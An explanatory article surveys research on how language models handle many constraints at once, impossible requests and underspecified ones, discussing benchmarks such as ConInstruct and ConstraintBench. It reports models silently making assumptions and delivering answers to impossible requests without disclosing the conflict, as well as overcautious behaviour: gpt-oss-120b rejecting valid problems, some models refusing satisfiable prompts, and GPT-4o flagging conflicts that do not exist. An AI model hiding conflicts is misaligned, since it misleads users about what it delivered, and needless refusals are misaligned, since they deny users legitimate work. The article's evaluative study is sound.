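# Testing language models with interacting constraints and underspecified requests

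## Solvable, impossible and underspecified requests

People use language models to plan events, check engineering calculations, write code and carry out long office tasks through other software. Many of these requests come with conditions, such as a budget, a deadline or a word limit. Researchers test how well models handle them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) point out in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* that reasoning benchmarks mostly assume a correct answer exists. Real requests often have no correct answer, or leave out something the answer depends on.

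A growing number of studies test language models with deliberately difficult requests. Some requests set many conditions at once, some set conditions that cannot all hold, and some leave out a fact that decides the answer. The researchers check whether the model meets every condition, reports that no answer could, or asks for the missing fact. Often it does none of these and instead makes an assumption that nobody stated. A small planning problem can introduce the concepts behind these experiments.

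### Constraints and the feasible region

Someone asks a model to plan a workshop. Food costs $20 per person and the room costs $100 an hour. The workshop must have at least 20 attendees, last at least 4 hours and stay within a $1,000 budget.

A constraint is a condition that an acceptable answer must meet, whether the user stated it or the situation implies it. (That nobody can feed half a person is a constraint too, though no user would bother to write it down.) If *n* is the number of people and *h* the number of hours, the three stated constraints are:

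- 20*n* + 100*h* ≤ 1,000
- *n* ≥ 20
- *h* ≥ 4

The feasible region is the set of all answers that meet every constraint. Here, a graph can show it, with people on the horizontal axis and hours on the vertical axis. The two minimums exclude everything left of 20 people and below 4 hours, and the budget excludes everything above a sloping line. The remaining region is a triangle with corners at (20 people, 4 hours), (30, 4) and (20, 6). The cheapest plan is at (20, 4) and costs $800. The other two corners use the whole budget.

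The constraints interact because each extra hour costs as much as five lunches. A plan for 28 people and 6 hours satisfies both minimums but exceeds the budget, since it costs $1,160. Anyone can check a finished plan one constraint at a time, but building a plan that way is risky because choosing a large headcount first may leave too little money for the room.

The same description covers requests without arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The feasible region is the set of all texts that meet these requirements. Nobody can draw this region, but a simple program can test whether a given text belongs to it.

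A feasible region can be tiny without being empty. Suppose the workshop's organiser adds that the plan must spend at least $990, that the venue rents by the whole hour, and that people sit at tables of four with no empty chair. Costs now move in steps of $20, so only plans that cost exactly $1,000 qualify: 30 people for 4 hours, 25 for 5, or 20 for 6. Only the last has a headcount divisible by four, so it is the only valid plan. The request is now difficult in the ordinary sense, because a model that returns a different plan has made a mistake and a better model would find the right one.

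### When no plan exists

If the minimum length in the three original constraints rises to 7 hours, the cheapest plan is 20 people for 7 hours, at $400 for food and $700 for the room. The $1,100 total is over budget, so the feasible region is empty. Such a request is infeasible, meaning that no answer meets all its constraints.

The conflict comes from the budget, the 7-hour minimum and the group size together. With a larger budget, 20 people can meet for 7 hours. With a shorter minimum, the old $800 plan works. With a smaller group, $1,000 pays for the room for 7 hours and lunch for 15. Any two of the constraints can be met together, but all three cannot, so they form what the literature calls a minimal conflicting set. Only the user knows which of the three matters least, so a useful reply reports the conflict and the possible ways to resolve it. A reply that presents a neat 6-hour workshop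 without mentioning the missing hour looks like a good answer, and a hurried reader may well accept it.

### When a fact is missing

In another version of the request, the 4-hour minimum is restored and the user writes that the whole department will attend, without giving its size. The workshop costs $900 for 25 people, which fits the budget, but $1,200 for 40, in which case no plan exists. The request is therefore solvable or impossible depending on the department's size, and the cutoff is 30 people.

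This request is underspecified because it omits information needed to tell which of several materially different answers the user wants. A model can ask for the headcount, look it up if it has access to a staff list, or reply that the plan works for up to 30 people. Which of these is best depends on how disruptive a question would be and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The model can also assume 25 people without telling the user.

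A request with many possible answers is not underspecified if the user would accept any of them. The original request did not fix the headcount either, but the organiser was free to invite 20 people or 27 and was content with any plan in the triangle. In the department's case, the number is a fact about the world, and most guesses at it are wrong.

The distinction therefore depends partly on the user's situation and not only on the wording of the request, which complicates building tests by deleting words. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from complete office and programming tasks and removes details from them. Sometimes the removal leaves a different task that is also complete. In the paper's example, a request to find all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request to find all users. A model that carries out the new request has made no mistake, so *LHAW* discards such items. Deleting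 the workshop's minimum length would have the same effect, because a one-hour meeting for $500 would then be acceptable and the model would have no particular reason to ask about the length.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It describes a problem as a set of variables, the values each may take, the constraints among them, the known values, and one target variable. The problem is underspecified if and only if the constraints and known values together do not determine the target. In the paper's simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. The equation is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, but *x*₀ is not given. Asking one question, how many eggs she started with, makes the problem solvable, and a program can verify that this is the right question.

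This precise definition suits problems with a single correct value. Taken literally, it would also count the original workshop request as underspecified if the target were the headcount, because the request doesn't determine whether 20 or 27 people should come. The looser definition works better for open-ended requests, although applying it requires some judgement about what the user would accept.

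### When the wording has two readings

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose 30 people will attend and the organiser asks for "four hours with an hour for lunch". If lunch falls within the four hours, the workshop costs exactly $1,000 and fits the budget. If lunch is extra, the room is needed for five hours and the bill is $1,100. Each reading gives a complete problem with a definite answer, and the only missing information is which reading the organiser meant.

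Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from underspecification by the stage at which each arises. Ambiguity arises while a reader is translating the request into variables and constraints, because the same words can describe several problems. Underspecification arises later, when the reader has settled on one problem and finds that a value is missing.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, treat a factual question as ambiguous if it has more than one correct answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a clarification as a rewritten question that has exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original. They add that ambiguity in the question is separate from what the model knows. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no second answer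 to consider, although the question is still ambiguous. So when a model fails to ask which film the user means, it may be because it doesn't know both films rather than because it tends to guess.

The line between ambiguous and underspecified requests is blurry in practice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists "Who was the president?" as ambiguous because the answer depends on the year, but the question could equally be called underspecified because the year is missing. Much of the literature uses "ambiguous" for both. "Underspecified" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a training procedure that can produce many different models with equally good test scores, which then behave differently in real use.

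The categories are worth keeping apart because models handle some better than others, and a combined average would hide the weaker results. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of flawed requests for recommendations, reports that models noticed the flaw in only 10% of underspecified requests on average, compared with 77% of requests that rested on an unsupported premise.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these failures

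A model that checks whether a request is solvable and complete before answering gains nothing from the check on a benchmark that contains only complete, solvable questions. It gets the same score as a model that is equally good at solving but always answers, or a slightly lower one if it sometimes wrongly flags a question. Adding more questions of the same type will not show the benefit of checking.

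Telling the two apart requires a stress test, D'Amour and colleagues' term for an evaluation that uses specially designed inputs to check an explicit expectation about a model's behaviour. In one type, the contrastive evaluation, the tester deliberately changes an input and observes how the output changes. The workshop with a 4-hour minimum and the workshop with a 7-hour minimum are a matched pair of inputs for such a test.

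In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) built 30 pairs of this kind from mechanics problems and gave them to 14 models. One problem in each pair is valid. In the other, a single changed value or premise makes the situation physically impossible, such as a load that would make the beam collapse. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A separate set of 25 valid problems measured solving ability.

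A model's score on valid problems does not show whether it will reject impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 valid problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Across all 14 models, the two abilities are loosely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.70). Not all language models have this weakness, since three of the newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems.

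The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the valid twins. Each time, the only reason it gave was that the answer was hard to compute by hand. Without the valid twins, the 10 rejections would have looked like a modest success.

The evidence on missing information is similar. Li and colleagues gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary value, along with a list of possible questions, and counted how often the models picked a question that would supply it. The models, which are now old and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored above 80% on school mathematics but below 50% on logic and planning. They had trouble finding the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

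Hosseini and colleagues tested later models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b) on questions about ranked preferences, such as whether a person prefers one item to another. They paired questions that the given rankings settle with questions that the rankings leave open. Accuracy was much lower on the open questions, and close to zero in several settings. On these questions, they initially marked any reply that committed to an answer as wrong, even if it stated the assumption behind the answer. When they rescored the replies that stated an assumption as correct, the accuracy gap barely changed.

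### Where the tests came from

This research combines two lines of work. The first tests instruction following, and its usual reference point is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions but satisfied only 76.89% of the prompts in full. Zhou and colleagues noticed that randomly combined instructions can conflict, as when a prompt demands five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and they removed illogical prompts from the set. The second line of work studies unclear questions. In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 queries and asked models to distinguish the ambiguous ones from the clear ones. ChatGPT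 was right 54.25% of the time, not much better than guessing. They counted missing details ("Suggest me some gifts for my mother") and even contradictions as ambiguity. More recent benchmarks include some impossible prompts like those IFEval removed. Vasileva also screens unsatisfiable combinations from her main test, but adds a separate set of 444 deliberately impossible prompts, including one that forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone".

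## Meeting several constraints at once

A response that meets seven of eight constraints is still a failure if the user needed all eight. The same model can therefore look dependable when measured by its per-constraint pass rate, the share of individual constraints it meets, and unreliable when measured by its joint pass rate, the share of requests on which it meets every constraint.

### The product rule

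Suppose a model meets each of *k* constraints with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its joint pass rate, the probability that it meets all of them, is then *p*ᵏ. With eight constraints, the joint rate is 43% if the model meets each one 90% of the time, and 92% if it meets each one 99% of the time. To meet all eight 90% of the time, it needs to meet each one 98.7% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. With eight constraints each met 90% of the time, the joint rate could be as high as 90%, if all the failures fell in the same tenth of the responses, or as low as 20%, if no response missed more than one constraint. Researchers can't work out the joint rate from the per-constraint rate alone, so they have to measure it.

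### Up to twelve constraints in one prompt

Vasileva measured both rates with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt gives a topic and 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. The types include exact word counts, banned letters, tables with a fixed number of rows, sentences in alphabetical order and small logic puzzles. She tested 15 models from eight families, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

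A program checks every constraint. Using another language model as the judge instead can give very different results. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) kept a task fixed and raised the number of instructions to ten. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that, in that study, a judge model accepted 65.7% of the responses to ten instructions, while programs accepted 21.3%.

Some combinations of constraints contradict each other, so Vasileva's prompt generator screens them. It always rejects certain pairs, such as sentence lengths that must both rise steadily and alternate between short and long. It also uses arithmetic to check whether the values it has drawn are compatible. For example, six sentences of at least ten words each cannot fit into a text of exactly 50 words. When a combination fails, the generator draws another. It rejects about 32% of draws with four constraints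 and about 98% with twelve.

Passing this screen does not prove that an answer exists. The paper's list of forbidden pairs omits at least one contradiction: a text that must state its own word count in numerals cannot also avoid digits. If the code follows the list, some prompts in the main test had no valid answer. (A random draw of eight constraints contains any given pair about 4% of the time.)

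On average, the models met a single constraint about 71% of the time. Each additional constraint cut the per-constraint success rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva's formula for the rate with k constraints is 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹. She fitted it to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The joint rate falls because longer prompts contain more constraints to miss and because the models miss each one more often. With eight constraints per prompt, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts.

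GPT-5.5 was the best model by a wide margin, but its joint rate fell below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer. Kimi K2.6 failed more than half of the prompts with only one constraint. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it does not show how much the newest models have improved on these thresholds.

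As constraints were added, pass rates for structural constraints, such as exact word or sentence counts, fell about twice as fast relative to their initial levels as pass rates for constraints on letters and vocabulary. Many failures were near misses. When no word was allowed to repeat, responses averaged 78.6% in partial credit, but only 28.4% passed.

### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, which would make the joint rate roughly the product of the single rates. Her main evidence is the correlation between failures for each pair of constraints, where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always fail together. The correlation averages 0.067 over 601 pairs, and just over half the pairs lie within 0.05 of zero.

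Her headline figures seem to contradict this. If eight constraints were independent and each passed 40.7% of the time, all eight would pass together less than 0.1% of the time (0.407⁸). The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Averaging across models with very different success rates explains part of the gap. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising these rates to the eighth power magnifies the differences. If constraints were met independently, GPT-5.5 would meet all eight on 17% of prompts, and most of the other models would do so on less than 1%. Calculating the product separately for each of the 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%, which is still only about a quarter of the observed rate.

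Differences between constraints can widen the gap too, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose half of the prompts each contain eight constraints that the model meets 80% of the time, and the other half each contain eight that it meets 1% of the time. The average per-constraint rate is about 40%, but the joint rate is 8%, nearly all of it from the easy prompts. Shuffling the constraints at random across the prompts would remove this effect, because almost every prompt would then contain a few that the model nearly always fails. The screening might create some of this clustering, because it discards most draws at the higher counts.

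The rest of the gap has to come from correlated failures. Even a weak correlation has a noticeable effect because eight constraints form 28 pairs. In a beta-binomial model where every pair has the reported average correlation of 0.067, the expected joint rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

Some causes of correlation are easy to identify. A response with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter, and failures on these two constraints have a correlation of 0.50. Refusals can fail many constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Vasileva's average probably understates such effects because she took the median across models for each pair of constraints, and the median hardly changes if a few models tend to fail either all the constraints or none.

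The clustering also appears within single models. With five constraints per prompt, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints. If the constraints were independent, it would have met all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time, since its joint rate first fell below 50% at six constraints. For GPT-5.5 at six constraints, independence predicts a joint rate of 40%, but the actual rate was at least 50%. The product rule explains why joint rates collapse as constraints are added, but it predicts the collapse at too few constraints.

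Vasileva made her own prediction of how often models would pass if they met each constraint independently, and found that they did better than predicted at nearly every number of constraints. The gap was largest, at 26 percentage points, for prompts with one constraint. Constraints cannot interact in such a prompt, so the gap must come from the prediction itself, which seems to use pass rates averaged over prompts with any number of constraints.

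The near-independence of failures may also be limited to writing tasks. In an earlier version of the work, Vasileva tested ten models on selecting images under up to eight constraints. The correlation between failures was 0.89, and how accurately the model perceived the scene explained most of it.

### Faults in the scoring

The models had to put their final text between answer tags, and the checkers were meant to score only that text. Twelve models used the tags in at least 90% of their responses, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in 47%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the checkers scored the whole response, including any working, so a remark such as "avoid the letter j" counted as a use of the letter. Vasileva treats a missing tag as a separate instruction-following failure, which is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how well a model combines constraints.

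The limit on response length had a similar effect. Most models could produce up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per response. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five with a larger limit.

Vasileva also audited the checkers. In an earlier version with 30 constraint types, about 10% of the recorded failures were questionable, mostly because a model had met a constraint and then broken it in a note saying it had done so. A later audit found more errors, most of which she fixed before the final analysis. The one that remains affects a ranking puzzle, where about 27% of the failures she sampled were correct rankings in a list format the checker could not read.

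Other faults inflated the models' scores. Of the responses that passed the constraint requiring code blocks, 82.4% had empty blocks.

Joint rates are very sensitive to mistakes of this kind, because one false failure fails the whole prompt. If a checker wrongly failed just 2% of correctly met constraints, a perfect model would score only 85% on prompts with eight constraints. The overall decline is too steep for such errors to explain, but they could easily have moved the measured threshold from seven to six.

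### Planning, retries and reminders

If errors on single constraints cause the collapse, organising the work better should not help much, but extra attempts should help. Vasileva tested both remedies on three models. Telling the models to plan before writing had no consistent effect, and the strongest model did slightly worse. Having them check and revise their responses in a second pass raised the joint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

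Retries helped more. Vasileva let GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick try each prompt five times and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt met every constraint. This raised the joint rate by up to 22 to 24 points. Five independent attempts should have added 51 to 54 points, but the models tended to fail the same prompts every time. A user would also need a checker to find a successful attempt among the five. Neither retries nor revision moved the threshold by more than two constraints.

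Kutomanov writes that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings performance back to 90–100%, but that figure comes from Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) and measures something else.

Mittal gave models one formatting constraint, such as writing in capitals, and then added an unrelated task, such as a set of arithmetic problems. o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B met the constraint 86% to 89% of the time without the extra task and 67% to 88% of the time with it. Compliance fell most for constraints on the end of the response and barely fell for bans on words or commas. When the constraint appeared under a prominent heading and the prompt ended with a reminder, the rates were 90% to 100%.

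The prompt with the reminder also dropped the original request for a piece of writing, leaving only the constraint and the extra task. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models having less to do, which would help explain why they often did better with a reminder and an extra task than they had with no extra task.

Mittal's result also concerns a single constraint at a time. When Mittal combined up to five constraints in one prompt, joint compliance still fell sharply, which is compatible with Vasileva's findings. Vasileva says the per-constraint rate has to improve. A reminder may raise that rate, but she did not test reminders.

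In his own experiment, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, a list of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This figure isn't directly comparable with Vasileva's five or six constraints because the two use different standards. If each of the 37 rules applied once and the errors were independent, the whole text would be right only 15% of the time. Replacing a word is also much simpler than controlling the length of every sentence.

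### Constraints that compete for the same resource

Many writing constraints barely affect each other. For example, banning a word seldom changes the number of paragraphs. In a planning problem, however, several constraints usually draw on the same money, hours or vehicles, so correcting one violation can cause another. The success rates for individual constraints are then an even poorer guide to how often a model meets all of them at once.

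*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning problems from ten fields of operations research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently. Each prompt described a business situation, its constraints and a goal, such as minimising cost. The models had to produce a plan without using a solver (a program that searches for the best valid plan). The researchers had already run a solver on each problem to confirm that a valid plan existed and find the best one. They counted a model's plan as optimal if it met every constraint and came within 0.1% of the solver's result.

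GPT-5.2-pro did best, with feasible plans for 65.0% of the problems and optimal plans for 30.5%. The other models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The averages over all six models varied enormously between fields:

| Field | Feasible plans | Optimal plans | Median gap from the optimum among feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
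| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio choice | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% |

The six models produced no optimal plans in three fields. This means very little for crew assignment, where they produced only one feasible plan in 120 attempts. It is more informative for facility location, where the task is to choose which depots to open and which customers each should serve. The models produced 102 feasible plans there, and the best cost 0.80% more than the cheapest possible plan. In vehicle routing, they produced 50 feasible plans, none within 0.1% of the shortest total distance.

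Tso and colleagues suggest that the models rely on sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap depots and assigning nearby customers to them. These often produce a valid plan but miss the exact trade-off that makes a plan optimal. The paper's example suggests another possible explanation for the facility location results. The sample prompt requires exactly one centre to serve each dealership, but the mathematical formulation lets the solver split a customer's demand between several. If the solver did so, its "optimal" plan could be cheaper than any plan the prompt allowed.

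The very low scores also need caution. In project planning, all six models scheduled tasks for too short a time on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues attribute this to a systematic misunderstanding by the models, but the wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, since models from three companies made the same mistake. For example, a three-period task that starts in period 1 finishes in period 3 or period 4, depending on the convention for counting periods. In bin packing, the most common error was referring to a bin that did not exist, which is different from being unable to balance constraints.

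The crew assignment errors look more like a real failure to meet several constraints at once. Workers needed the right qualifications, each task needed enough hours, and the workload had to stay balanced. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but moving hours to cover one task can upset the balance or leave another task short. The 1,346 violations fell into 38 kinds.

### Tightening a schedule step by step

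Unlike ConstraintBench, *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) adjusts the difficulty of its problems in a controlled way. A model must schedule a set of jobs, some of which have to finish before others can start. The number of these ordering rules equals the level, from 1 to 200. The generator does not add a rule that the existing rules already imply. For example, if job A has to precede job B and B has to precede job C, it will not add a rule that A must precede C.

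A second series of problems adds periods when equipment is unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of jobs that must not overlap. A solver confirms that every problem has a valid schedule, and a separate program checks the model's answer. Jain and Wetter report each model's "breakpoint", the first level at which it solves fewer than seven of the ten problems.

Among the models of mid-2025, Grok 4 stayed above the threshold for all 200 levels when there were only ordering rules, but reached its breakpoint at level 40 with the additional constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's breakpoint fell from level 199 to level 50 on schedules of comparable structure. GPT-5 and o3 stayed above the threshold throughout both series. Jain and Wetter conclude that the main difficulty is the interaction between constraints, since long chains of ordering rules caused the best models little trouble.

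The comparison supports this only in part, because the second series also has more constraints and a harder kind of problem. With ordering rules alone, the model can take the jobs in any permitted order. Once jobs also compete for equipment and have to meet deadlines, an early choice can make a later job impossible, and the model may have to go back and change that choice.

The breakpoints are also less precise than they look. A model with a constant 85% chance of solving each problem has a 5% chance of solving fewer than seven out of ten at any given level. It would therefore reach a "breakpoint" at around level 20 on average, without any decline in ability. Feasibility averaged over all levels is a steadier measure, and Jain and Wetter report a version of this average, scaled from 0 to 1, that gives later levels more weight.

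By that measure, o3 scored 0.931 on the abstract problems with all types of constraint, but 0.214 on problems with the same structure presented as the relocation of a data centre. Grok 4 did better on the data-centre problems, scoring 0.483 compared with 0.183 on the abstract ones. A high score on one set of interacting constraints is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. According to Labelbox's *Announcing R-ConstraintBench* (2025), the errors by Grok 4 and Gemini were mainly overlaps between jobs that were not allowed to run at the same time, while GPT-5 and o3 more often broke the ordering rules.

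### More constraints or fewer valid answers

The number of constraints does not determine the size of the feasible region. Adding a limit of 50 attendees to the original workshop request leaves the region unchanged, because the budget already limits attendance to 30. Lowering the budget from $1,000 to $920 instead adds no constraint but removes almost two-thirds of the region. Only one plan is feasible at $800, and none is feasible at $799.

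This distinction helps explain why models fail. If a model loses track of long lists, a redundant rule about attendance could hurt its performance. If it struggles to find one of a few valid plans, the lower budget should hurt it more. Constraint Saturation Evaluation usually doesn't separate these causes, because adding a constraint lengthens the prompt and normally rules out some texts. R-ConstraintBench has the same limitation because it deliberately leaves out redundant ordering rules.

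Tso and colleagues plan to vary the size of the feasible region separately by replacing loose limits with limits based on the solver's best plan, such as a budget of 1.15 times the lowest possible cost. For the workshop, whose cheapest plan costs $800, the budget would be $920. They have also developed a tool that searches for the point where tightening a limit leaves no valid plan, so that testers can create impossible problems that differ only slightly from solvable ones.

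## Requests that no answer can satisfy

When a limit is so tight that no valid plan remains, better searching cannot help. A useful reply then takes four separate abilities:

- detecting the conflict, which means answering correctly when someone asks whether one exists
- proving it, for example by adding up the cost of the cheapest possible plan
- telling the user about it in an ordinary reply, without anyone asking
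- proposing which constraint to relax, and by how much

A model can have some of these abilities and lack the others, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

### Finding a minimal conflicting set

The impossible workshop has a $1,000 budget and must include at least 20 people and last at least 7 hours. No plan can meet all three constraints, but a plan can meet any two, so the three form a minimal conflicting set.

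Suppose the organiser adds that the room seats 50. The request now has four constraints, and a procedure called deletion filtering can identify the three that cannot all be met together. It removes each constraint in turn and restores it only if the remaining constraints allow a valid plan.

1. Remove the 50-seat limit. The cheapest plan still costs $1,100, so the limit stays out.
2. Remove the budget. Twenty people can now meet for 7 hours, so the budget goes back in.
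3. Remove the 20-person minimum. Fifteen people for 7 hours cost exactly $1,000, so the minimum goes back in.
4. Remove the 7-hour minimum. Twenty people for 4 hours cost $800, so this minimum goes back in too.

The procedure needs only one check per constraint. Simple arithmetic is enough for the workshop, but larger problems need a solver. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) used a solver this way to find conflicts in programs that language models had written.

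A "minimal" set contains no superfluous constraints, but it may not be the smallest possible set or the only one. If the venue is also free for only 5 hours, the 7-hour minimum conflicts with that limit whatever the budget. Deletion filtering then finds one conflict or the other, depending on the order of the checks. It ends with the original three constraints if it removes the 5-hour limit first, and with the two time limits if it removes the budget first. A user who hears only about the budget and raises it to $1,100 still has an impossible request.

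### Which constraint models give up

Vasileva used her deliberately impossible prompts to see which constraints models would break. When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word 73% to 100% of the time and avoided the letter 0% to 7% of the time. Adding two to six unrelated constraints hardly changed this.

She explains the results by proposing that models tend to include something concrete rather than avoid something abstract, follow prohibitions rather than requirements, and use sentence patterns that resemble natural prose. Two results did not match how reliably models had followed the constraints in her main test. For these, she suggests that models keep whichever constraint took more planning.

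A simpler explanation fits all of these results. In each pair, the constraint that survived more often is also the one that models met more often when it was the only constraint in the prompt:

| Constraint that survived more often | Survived | Met when alone | Competing constraint | Survived | Met when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | 73–100% | 98% | Banned letter | 0–7% | 47% |
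| No digits | 84–91% | 99% | Numbers with a set total | 0% | 49% |
| Alternating sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Steadily changing sentence lengths | 7% | 52% |
| Last word of a sentence starts the next | 62% | 86% | No repeated words | 2% | 47% |
| Ordering puzzle | 33% | 65% | Banned letter | 7% | 47% |

The models may therefore have no priorities among constraints and just satisfy the ones they are good at. Five pairs are too few to tell, and the last two rows rest on only three prompts each. The scoring is also biased against the letter ban. A text that avoids "e" everywhere except in "telephone" is arguably the best compromise, but the checker counts the ban as broken.

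These figures show which constraints models break, but not whether they tell the user. The scoring programs check only the constraints, so a reply gets no credit for warning that the request is impossible, and the warning could even be counted as breaking a constraint. For example, a reply explaining that "telephone" cannot appear in a text without "e" contains the word itself, so a checker that scored the explanation would record that the model used the required word and broke the ban on "e".

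Vasileva's counts of the impossible prompts also disagree. The main text gives 444, but an appendix describes 19 types with three topics each, which makes 57. The larger number fits her other data better. She reports 55,645 checks of single constraints on impossible prompts. Even with twelve constraints in every prompt, 57 prompts and 15 models would produce only about 10,000. The 57 are probably the purpose-built contradictions, because the appendix also mentions 389 prompts in which many constraints clash at once. (That makes 446, so a small discrepancy remains.)

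### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ConInstruct* mainly to test whether models tell the user when constraints conflict. They wrote 100 simple requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and had GPT-4o add six kinds of constraint to each. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected the results. In one request, an email must have exactly five sentences, but a later constraint requires at least ten. The finished set has 864 conflicts, an average of 8.6 per request.

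In the detection test, the models had to classify requests by whether their constraints conflicted. Some requests contained one conflict and others had none. He and colleagues report F1 scores, which fall when a model misses conflicts or flags conflicts that don't exist. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%.

He and colleagues list random guessing at about 50%, but answering "yes" every time would score about 66% on this mix of requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, barely above that baseline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found nearly every conflict, but its scores on the separate kinds of conflict imply that it also flagged 26 of the 100 requests that had none, compared with 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

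He and colleagues then gave six models conflicting requests as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. GPT-4o simply wrote the text in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in the other 9% it chose a solution itself and said so. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open-weight model, recognised almost every request with more than two conflicts when asked directly, but it also usually didn't mention them in its replies.

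The Claude models were more likely to acknowledge the problem when a request contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. A single contradiction in a long request is probably more common in practice, and it is the case models were least likely to acknowledge.

Instructing models to look for conflicts first and ask about them made them ask about real conflicts more often, but also about conflicts that did not exist. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked about conflicts in 40% of requests that had none. The false alarm rate for the three other models in this test was between 22% and 53%. If one request in ten contained a conflict, about four in five of GPT-4o's questions would be unnecessary.

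The design may make the models' failure to mention the contradiction look worse than it is. The contradicting constraint always came at the end of the request, so a reader could take "at least ten sentences" as a change of mind that replaces "exactly five". The models seem to have treated some conflicts this way, since in a separate test that varied the order, they were more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. Even so, a user who had forgotten the earlier constraint would want to be told about the conflict.

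### Why an impossible request needs a solvable twin

The false alarms in ConInstruct show how a model can look good at detecting conflicts just by reporting many of them. Hosseini and colleagues found an extreme case in matching markets, where the task is to pair up members of two groups who have ranked each other.

Suppose Ana and Ben are applying for internships at a clinic and a school, which have one place each. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning an intern and an employer who both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A stable matching always exists if nobody's ranking contains a tie.

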